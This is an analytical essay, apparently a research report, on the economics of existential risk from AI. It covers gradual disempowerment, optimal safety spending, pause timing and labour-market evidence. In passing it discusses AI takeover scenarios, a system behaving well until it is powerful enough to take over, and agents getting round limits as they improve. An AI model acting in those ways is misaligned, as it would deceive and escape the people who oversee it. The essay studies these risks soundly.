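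*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate how well institutions serve people now. If the feedback meant to correct institutions is already weak, people may be slow to notice a change. The rest of the argument is no less worrying if the starting point is worse than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

Votes and property are harder to dismiss. Most retirees in rich countries produce little for the market, yet they live on pensions and savings that the law protects, and perhaps everyone could live that way. The comparison is imperfect because retirees live among workers who expect to retire and want the same protection. Savings would also have to include a stake in whichever companies own the AI economy, and somebody would have to keep enforcing the owners' rights. Kulveit and colleagues describe a democracy in which politicians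 still pass the laws, but AI systems advise them, draft the texts and carry them out. Elections could become a formality in such a state, but this is not inevitable. A government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect them, but it does not automatically have a reason to turn on them. The argument does not settle how long laws and habits can hold out against changed incentives.

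Redistribution, the main remedy for falling wages, can make the political problem worse by making people more dependent on a state that needs them less and less. Kulveit and colleagues call this a "shifted burden" because the state must then be trustworthy enough to make up for an economy that no longer pays people.

### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

If AI does what its owners want, the owners will probably keep their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that citizens might lose influence to business executives, officials and other owners of capital. But it says it is hard to see how the people at the top of governments and AI companies could lose control unless the AI was misaligned. On this view, gradual disempowerment is either a slow AI takeover or a route to rule by a few people.

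In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit responded to a related proposal, to give everyone a loyal personal AI. He thought this would help only at the margin because people aren't the only actors with goals. For illustration, he gives individuals 60% of the world's power to act, and companies and states 20% each. If AI doubles what individuals can do but quadruples what companies and states can do, the individuals' share falls to 43% (120 out of 280), even though every personal AI is perfectly loyal.

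This reply is more convincing for ordinary people than for those in charge. A chief executive does have to serve the company to some extent and may be fired for putting human interests above profit. But a small group with secure control of a country and its AI would face much less of this pressure, unless it had powerful rivals. So without misalignment, the argument is stronger for most people losing power than for everyone losing it. Permanent rule by a few could still be an existential catastrophe, depending on how they ruled. An assessor should count it separately from AI takeover, because making AI more obedient reduces the risk of takeover but could help a small group stay in power.

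### Slow decisions and the pressure to delegate

Companies and armies may hand decisions to AI long before anyone chooses to put AI in charge. In Growiec and Prettner's model, managing a firm, governing a country and commanding an army are tasks like any other, and the economy needs them all. If people keep these tasks while machines speed up the rest, human decisions become the bottleneck.

Suppose redesigning a product takes 100 days of work plus 5 days of waiting for managers' approval. AI that works a hundred times faster cuts the work to 1 day, but the firm still waits 5 days for approval, so the redesign takes 6 days. A rival that lets AI approve the work at the same speed finishes in just over one day. If AI then becomes ten times faster again, the firm that waits for managers still needs 5.1 days, while its rival needs about a tenth of a day. The rival's speed advantage grows from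 about sixfold to nearly fiftyfold, so better AI puts firms that keep people involved at a greater disadvantage.

Growiec and Prettner think somebody would take such an opportunity before long. They consider the pressure to do so strongest in war, where armies already use AI to identify targets and steer drones. They also expect decisions to become concentrated in one system, because a small lead in ability could grow as the leading system gets more computing power and improves itself. Because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's, they expect the transfer of power to be irreversible.

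A similar mechanism could operate inside governments. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. He thinks giving officials better tools for managing their attention would not help, because slow deliberation would still seem inefficient. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, describes a version of this in ordinary work. Deferring to AI can leave people with a distorted picture of the world or with judgements that aren't really their own, though it is not harmful in itself. Teams of people and AI could drive out people working alone if they worked faster or more cheaply, even if their work reflected human values less well.

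The argument assumes that deciding faster is worth a great deal. If the redesigned product also needs 60 days of physical testing that AI can't shorten, the careful firm takes 66 days and its rival 61, so the rival finishes only 8% sooner. The pressure should therefore be much stronger in software, finance and cyber defence than in construction or medicine. The argument also assumes that people's decisions delay the work. But a board that sets limits once a year, while the AI keeps working within them, causes almost no delay.

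The AI's decisions must also be good enough for their speed to be an advantage, and those who delegate must be unable to agree on limits. A country can require every firm within its borders to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, which removes the disadvantage of doing so. Growiec and Prettner doubt this would be enough, because other countries could refuse to do the same. Delegating a decision also differs from giving up the power to take it back. Shareholders delegate nearly everything to managers and can still dismiss them. For competition to lead to a permanent loss of control, people would also have to lose the ability to understand what the AI was doing, or to manage without it for long enough to replace it.

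### Why a richer world might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, are much more hopeful about growth. They assume the world is already dangerous, since nuclear weapons exist and biologists can engineer pathogens. Stagnation is therefore not safe. At a constant annual hazard of 0.1%, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand.

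Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology to reach a safe one. If this stage lasts 50 years at an annual hazard of 0.2%, the total risk is 1 − 0.998^50 = 9.5%. If faster growth shortens this stage to 20 years but raises the annual hazard to 0.3%, the total risk is 1 − 0.997^20 = 5.8%. People living through the faster path would have some reason to call it reckless, because the slower path would have exposed them to a risk of only 3.9% over the same 20 years. The slower path ends up with the higher total risk because it has 30 more dangerous years.

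This example assumes that a safe stage exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting one is that safety is a luxury, which people buy more of as they get richer. They describe the annual hazard with the formula

h = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, measured as the most that people could consume. The fraction they actually consume is x. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by going without dangerous products. The constant k sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much technology adds to it, and β measures how much sacrifice reduces it.

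In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level instead, x falls by half and the hazard becomes 2 × (½)² = half of what it was. People can become safer in this way without becoming poorer whenever β is greater than α. Otherwise, lowering the hazard means consuming less and less.

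When a society is poor, extra consumption is worth so much that a social planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and a year of life is worth more, so the planner eventually gives up a growing fraction of consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have proposed the same pattern for pollution. The prospect of faster future growth can make the hazard start falling sooner, because a better future is worth more protection today.

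Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with technology growing by 2% a year, γ at 1.5 and a hazard of about 0.1% today. The hazard rises to nearly 0.2% over roughly 25 years and then declines. In the simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. Jumping ten years ahead, and so skipping the risk of those ten years, would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

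In this example, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so most of the 35% risk comes after the peak and just 3 or 4 percentage points come before it. The decline also depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. It is unclear from existing estimates whether γ is above 1.

An earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, treated consumption as the source of the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology is a more plausible source, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. Without the link to consumption, he saw no strong reason in the model to expect the risk to fall. The newer version partly addresses this objection by letting technology raise the risk directly, but the fall in risk still depends on people being able and willing to buy enough safety.

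### When faster growth adds to the risk

The hazard above is a "state risk", which comes from being at a certain level of technology. A world with large nuclear arsenals faces this kind of risk every year, so leaving that state sooner reduces the total risk. A "transition risk" comes from introducing something new, such as switching on the first superintelligent system. Waiting ten years to do so doesn't add to this risk, and hurrying doesn't avoid it.

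To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. At ζ = 0, the hazard depends only on the state. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard, and above 1 the hazard rises faster than the speed. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 50 years of progress at a hazard of 0.2% a year carry a total risk of 9.5%. The same progress now takes 20 years, which is 2.5 times as fast.

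| ζ | Annual hazard at the faster speed | Total risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.32% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 22% |

The earlier figure of 0.3% corresponds to a ζ of about 0.44. Jones's models implicitly set ζ to 1, so in his work the planner decides how far to go, and the speed of getting there doesn't change the total risk. For AI, ζ could well be above 1. If companies release more capable systems twice as fast, they have half as long to test each one, and there may be no time to learn from the last failure.

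Safety policy can raise the value of ζ at which faster progress becomes harmful. If the planner responds to faster progress with more protection, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 when β and γ are both 2. This holds only once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, which is still about 25 years away in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Until then the threshold is 1. The formula also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

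A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) takes this as proof that slowing down is nearly always a mistake and that risk "is outrun". Yet it also quotes the paper's caveat that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The lowest-risk growth rate could also be positive but much lower than the current one. The paper therefore provides a strong argument against stopping all technology permanently, which few people propose, but a weaker one against slowing AI for a few years.

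Even more importantly, the main result concerns accelerating all technology together. If AI alone speeds up, protection could fail to keep pace. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard equals technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance of long-term survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero, because the hazard falls too slowly for its total over time to level off. AI might also speed up vaccines and cyber defences, which would make the acceleration more balanced, but that depends on what people use it for.

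*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that the case for hurrying may fail if today's risk is low and the peak in risk caused by AI is very high. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower AI risk by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk, and that delay would still reduce total risk after counting nuclear war and climate change. If the 1% means a percentage point, delay would remove about ten times as much risk as it added even with a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The 1% is the weak point, because nobody can measure it and it depends on somebody using the extra year to make AI safer.

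### Who would pay for the safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner weighs safety against consumption on everyone's behalf, but acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or overturn their result. Real governments and companies have other incentives. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, explains that dangerous capabilities bring their developers profits or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of safety goes to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. A country can therefore become richer and still underinvest in protection. Fear of rivals makes this worse, since a country that fears conquest may pursue dangerous technology however much its people consume, as a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* observes.

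The distribution of income also matters, because growth makes people willing to pay more for safety only if they share in it. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, an average American values a year of life at six years of consumption. If that person's consumption doubles, the figure rises to 13, and they would pay more than four times as much for a small reduction in risk. A worker whose consumption falls by 64%, as in Korinek and Suh's example of overnight automation, would value a year of life at only 1.5 years of their new, much lower consumption, and would pay about 91% less than before for the same reduction in risk. The formula exaggerates this fall, since it undervalues the lives of people on low incomes, but willingness to pay would still fall, because someone who can't pay the rent has little left to spend on protection against distant dangers.

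Owners would have more to lose as they got richer, so they might pay for safety themselves. But they would choose protection that suited them, which could mean a bunker or a private supply of vaccines that protects nobody else. The hopeful argument about growth therefore depends on ordinary people being able to make institutions respond to what they want, an ability that Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove.

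### Could job losses slow AI down?

Many people may lose their jobs to AI before it makes their votes matter less. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* sketches how their votes could affect the risk of catastrophe. AI changes growth and inequality, which change how people vote and therefore how politicians regulate AI. Regulation then affects how recklessly companies race each other. If voters forced a slowdown, gradual disempowerment might stop at an early stage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios partly because they assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power.

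This chain of effects is reasoning rather than a finding, and any step in it might not hold. There are small precedents. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but they could win because studios still needed them. Most American factory workers who lost out to Chinese imports received no compensation.

AI might provoke a stronger reaction because it threatens a larger and more influential group: the managers, professionals and office staff who lose most in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. But that reaction could come late. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until firms have automated most tasks, and then collapse. Voters would have little to complain about until late in this process, when firms and governments would already need them much less.

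Angry voters might also demand measures that do little for safety, such as cash payments, which would leave AI development unchanged, or limits on using AI in particular jobs. A ban on AI lawyers would protect lawyers' pay and reduce the economic gains, but it would not stop an AI company from using its best system to build a better one. A government worried about foreign rivals might even speed up military AI while restricting AI in offices. Job losses could also weaken the democracy that people would need to respond. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* also warns that unemployment might destabilise a political system and lead to lasting totalitarian rule.

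A forecast of job losses is therefore a poor reason to lower an estimate of existential risk unless the assessor can identify a specific policy that the losses make more likely. If that policy slows the development of dangerous systems, the assessor should lower the estimate. If it only slows their use at work, the assessor should lower the forecast of economic gains but leave the estimate of risk from the most advanced systems mostly unchanged.

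## Choosing how much to spend on safety and how long to wait

A planner can use Jones's risk cutoff, 4.9% in the main case, to decide whether to accept a fixed risk of extinction in return for faster growth. But people can also lower the risk before they take it, by paying for safety research, testing and defences, or by postponing the most dangerous systems until developers know how to make them safer. A planner who refuses an AI with a 6% risk today might accept it in five years if the risk has fallen to 3%.

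### A rule for spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI, and works out what a purely selfish person would pay to make it safer. The person has an income of y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

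u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where V is the value of the life still to come and β discounts it. An extra dollar spent on safety costs u′(c), the utility of the consumption given up. It gains −δ′(x) × βV, which is the fall in risk times the value of the future. At the best level of spending, the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(c × u′(c))

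Here, s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180 for an American ($10 million divided by $56,000).

For a low estimate, Jones sets the risk at 1% and effectiveness at 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income on safety.

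The full model assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, reducing the total risk to 0.75%. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. This share falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

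Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also runs ten million simulations with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. The best amount is highest when spending is moderately effective. It is lower, at 7.2%, if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, and also lower, at 12.5%, if it would remove 80%, because less spending is then needed.

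### Ten years of payments, counted once

The ten-year figures are inconsistent with Jones's valuation. He values eliminating all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and it removes only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to measure the benefit in years of consumption but count only one of the ten years of spending.

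If the sacrifice counts in every year, optimal spending in the same model is zero in the main case and at any risk below about 2.4%. The model gives Jones's answers when the risk is ten times as high, with spending of 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. These two risk levels are the median answers in AI Impacts' last two surveys, which set no ten-year deadline. The low estimate of 1.8% is correct for a single year of spending, or 0.18% a year if spread over ten years.

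Jones also argues from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that people will pay a lot to avoid dying, but it is weak support for a ten-year programme, because the pandemic was short and, as Jones concedes, nobody has established that 4% was the right amount.

### What the money would buy

Effectiveness is the least certain number in the rule. Jones cites no data for the 0.01 in his low estimate, and there is no data behind the 0.275 in the main case, which is effectiveness at the recommended level of spending and is 27 times as high. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes an AI system less likely to deceive its users, but not how much that lowers the chance of extinction.

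How quickly the returns to safety spending diminish matters as much as how large they are. In Jones's formula, the first dollar reduces risk hardly more than the trillionth. American GDP is about $28 trillion, and by this formula the first $10 billion would cut the risk by about 1 in 800,000. With 330 million Americans and a value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $4 billion, so even the first $10 billion would not be worth spending. In reality, some early safety research would probably reduce risk much more per dollar. If the first $10 billion cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $330 billion. One can therefore reject the 15.8% figure and still think that society spends far too little.

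Public spending figures are hard to compare with these targets because each covers only one programme. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. AI companies pay for safety research too, so the total is larger. But 0.18% of American GDP is about $50 billion a year, or 2,500 times those grants.

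### The case without future generations

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start from a list of measures instead of a formula. The measures include early detection of new diseases, prototype vaccines, steps to prevent nuclear war and AI safety research. The whole programme would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and estimate a 1.85% chance of one in the next decade.

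They assume the programme would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to people already alive.

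Most of these choices are cautious, but the 0.1 points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. Jones's formula implies that spending $400 billion on AI risk would lower it by only 0.005 points. A dollar therefore lowers risk at least 20 times as much in their calculation as in his, and 100 times as much on their 0.5-point estimate. This is why their programme passes the test, while Jones's main case fails it once all ten payments count.

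Only about $10 billion of the programme is for AI, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. By their valuation, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but we can't infer from a programme that mainly prevents pandemics that AI safety research would achieve it.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately give no weight to the people who would never be born after an extinction. A government that gave them full weight would have to cut pensions and medical care to achieve tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley argue that funding everything that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk almost as much as that policy would, and that voters could accept it. On measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, they would have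 governments spend only what people are willing to pay.

### Why nobody pays

One reason companies and governments don't spend more on safety, even if it is well worth the money, is that the buyer receives so little of the benefit. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each person. That comes to $50 million for the employees of a 5,000-person company and $3.3 trillion for all Americans. Even a company that knew the exact risk and cared about its staff would therefore spend much too little.

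Countries have the same problem on a larger scale. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They calculate that it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, which would therefore refuse to pay for it alone. A group of countries that shared the cost would all gain, but each would prefer that the others pay.

Andrew Leigh's lecture at the University of Tasmania, published by the Australian Treasury, adds reasons why governments may do too little to prevent catastrophes, and these would apply even to a single world government. Firefighters and insurers know that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, but no such record exists for extinction, so officials may underestimate the risk. Voters can see a government respond to a flood, but a government that prevents a catastrophe can't prove that one was coming.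 Many rich countries lacked protective equipment and tests when Covid-19 arrived, despite repeated warnings from SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks. An individual voter also gains almost nothing by studying such risks, since one vote changes so little.

Leigh concludes that uncertainty is a reason to do more, because nobody can learn from an extinction and try again. This argument is persuasive when the size of the risk is uncertain. Uncertainty about whether a safety measure works is different, because the money might achieve nothing when it could have saved lives elsewhere.

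### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody does safety research in the meantime, because people may learn how dangerous a technology is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). As Jones summarises it, delaying a technology with large harms and benefits can be best if the harms are irreversible. In their model, society adopts the technology a few sectors of the economy at a time as evidence of its safety accumulates.

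In a simple example, a sector can adopt an AI system now or wait a year, by which time everyone will know whether the system is dangerous. There is a 10% chance that it is. A safe system gains the sector 1 in the first year, while a dangerous one loses it 0.3 every year, because the sector can never go back. With a discount rate of 5% and no growth, all years together are worth 21 times the first. Adopting now rather than waiting gains 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average and loses 0.1 × 0.3 × 21 = 0.63 on average, so the sector should adopt now.

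Now let the gains and losses both grow by 2.5% a year. All years together are then worth 42 times the first, and the expected loss from adopting too early doubles to 1.26. Waiting still gives up only the first year's 0.9, so the sector should wait. For the same reason, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster potential growth can justify slower adoption. This result depends on the harm growing with the technology's productivity, as it might if criminals or hostile states used the same systems.

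The argument applies to extinction only if people can learn about the danger without going extinct. A year without a catastrophe is some evidence of safety, but such a year would also occur if a system were behaving well only until it was powerful enough to take over. People would therefore also need evidence from tests and smaller accidents.

### What a pause costs in growth

Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI assumes no growth after the planner switches it off. Tom Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With 10% growth from AI, an annual hazard of 1% and nearly logarithmic utility, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

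For log utility, the planner now stops when

v(c) = (g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ

where g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. With g₀ at 2% and ρ at 4%, the limit on v, the value of a year of life, falls from 10 to 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. AI adds only eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and the survivors have a richer future to lose. With γ = 2, the change takes the answer from four and a half years to none at all, for any discount rate below 7%.

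Houlden then lets the planner pause before using an AI that would raise growth to 30%. If a six-month pause cuts the annual hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, its effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.3%. The pause is most valuable when utility is nearly logarithmic, because the planner then runs the AI for decades and benefits from the lower hazard in each of those years. A low discount rate also makes the pause more valuable.

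If the hazard keeps falling by 10% for each year of waiting, the planner can choose how long to pause. In Houlden's original table, the best choice was no pause in most cases and a pause such as 5 or 13 years in the others, which would lower the hazard to 0.6% or 0.27%. In August 2025 he reported that his program had sometimes stopped at a local optimum instead of the best overall answer. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in more cases. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 4%, for example, the best pause is about six years, but it improves on immediate use by only about 0.2%. The two options are that close because the planner loses little by pausing and wouldn't have run the AI for long anyway.

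All of this assumes that the hazard declines during a pause. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless somebody does the safety work.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

A pause looks much more harmful if AI could cure ageing. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that some of them would have lived for centuries if superintelligence had arrived in time. He asks how long people now alive should delay superintelligence to maximise their own life expectancy.

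In his basic model, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before superintelligence, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. Afterwards the rate is m₁ = 0.07%. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from the launch by more than it costs in ordinary deaths. People should therefore launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which happens after

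t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if the risk is already that low. The table gives the best delay in years.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, waiting rarely reduces the risk enough to justify a delay, and if it improves very quickly, a short delay is enough.

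The model's annual death rate of 2.5% overstates the harm of waiting. Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. The model spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years the average person has left, but most of them come near the end of those years. With a death rate of 0.8%, someone facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about eleven years instead of eight months. The true wait is a little shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

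Whose lives count matters even more. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) considers the survival of humanity rather than of individuals. On that view, people should wait until the yearly improvement in safety is no larger than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The next table applies each rule to the same AI, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The last row assumes a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes.

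| What counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people now alive, 2.5% dying each year | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, discounting future years at 3% | 2.6 years | 15% |
| The same as the first row, with 0.8% dying each year | 11 years | 6% |
| Survival of humanity | 29 years | 0.9% |

Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore recommend delays of eight months and 29 years, because one treats superintelligence as a medical treatment for people alive today and the other wants to protect everyone who might come later. Binder noted with some worry that selfish actors should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole would, so teaching them safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

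Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, but Bostrom says his results support no particular policy. In the online version, he writes that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this out for length. Governments therefore have good reason not to use the delays in his paper as a guide, since their decisions also affect people not yet born.

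The best delay varies even among people now alive. An 80-year-old may not live to benefit from a later launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the sick and the dying, favours an earlier date. But if an effective treatment for ageing were discovered without superintelligence, people could wait much longer, because fewer would die in the meantime.

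### When to pause, and who could do it

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with the work. In his more detailed model, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", people often do best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

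Bostrom's advice depends on developers being able to stop at the critical moment. They would have to keep a very dangerous system contained while they studied it, with rivals close behind. Early in 2026, Bostrom judged that the leading developer was a few months ahead, a lead shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. An earlier slowdown might be easier to arrange and would give researchers time to learn how to contain such a system, even if they learned less per month than they would in a later pause.

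A fixed date is also worse than a rule that responds to evidence. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of passing three such tests is 12.5% for a system with a 50% risk, 51% for one with a 20% risk and 73% for one with a 10% risk. Tests like these would usually catch the worst systems but could hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They help only if whoever ordered them will act on a failure.

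In the simplest pause, the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. This needs no new law, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government can impose a longer pause on everyone in its territory, but an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes with less outside scrutiny. Developers might also move abroad. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended.

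An international agreement would prevent some of this if each side could check on the others. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could pause large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that the biggest computing centres were idle. He worries that a stricter global ban could become permanent or require an oppressive system to enforce it. A fixed end date would reduce that danger, but governments would have to choose it before they knew how long the safety work would take.

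## Checking an assessment against jobs data, interest rates and AI incidents

Anyone who has put numbers on both claims can keep checking them against statistics on jobs and output, long-term interest rates, and reports about AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Evidence helps only if it would look different depending on which claim is true.

| What AI is going to bring | Jobs and output | Long-term real interest rates | AI agents |
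|---|---|---|---|
| Neither large gains nor catastrophe | Small effects that level off | Ordinary | Mistakes that developers can fix |
| Lasting gains | Fast growth, starting in the work AI does best | High, if investors see it coming | More ability, used within the limits people set |
| Catastrophe without gains | Possibly nothing unusual | High, if investors see it coming | Agents get round limits more often as they improve |
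| Gains, then catastrophe | Fast growth | Highest, if investors see it coming | Agents get round limits more often as they improve |

No single column distinguishes all four rows. Jobs data are mostly evidence about the gains from AI, and the behaviour of AI agents is mostly evidence about the danger. The sudden catastrophe that Yudkowsky expects would not show up in jobs data beforehand, so good employment figures are no reason to think it less likely.

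### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, and divided the ranking into fifths.

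Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 as 100). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

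Firms have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline in young people's employment is steepest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it for help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces textbook knowledge than knowledge gained on the job, which beginners lack.

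Managers' stated intentions fit that explanation. In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity for entry-level work. They randomly described the work to each manager as either standardised or requiring judgement. Managers who read that it required judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Before reading either description, managers had said they expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. Managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy to fill.

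### Is AI the cause?

Harvard economist David Deming doubts that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. According to The Daily Upside, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it hard for managers to train beginners.

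Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell below growth in the least exposed, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Difference between occupations that the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
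|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, though other researchers who used online career profiles and job advertisements found that it explains much more. Education explains about half of the gap. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

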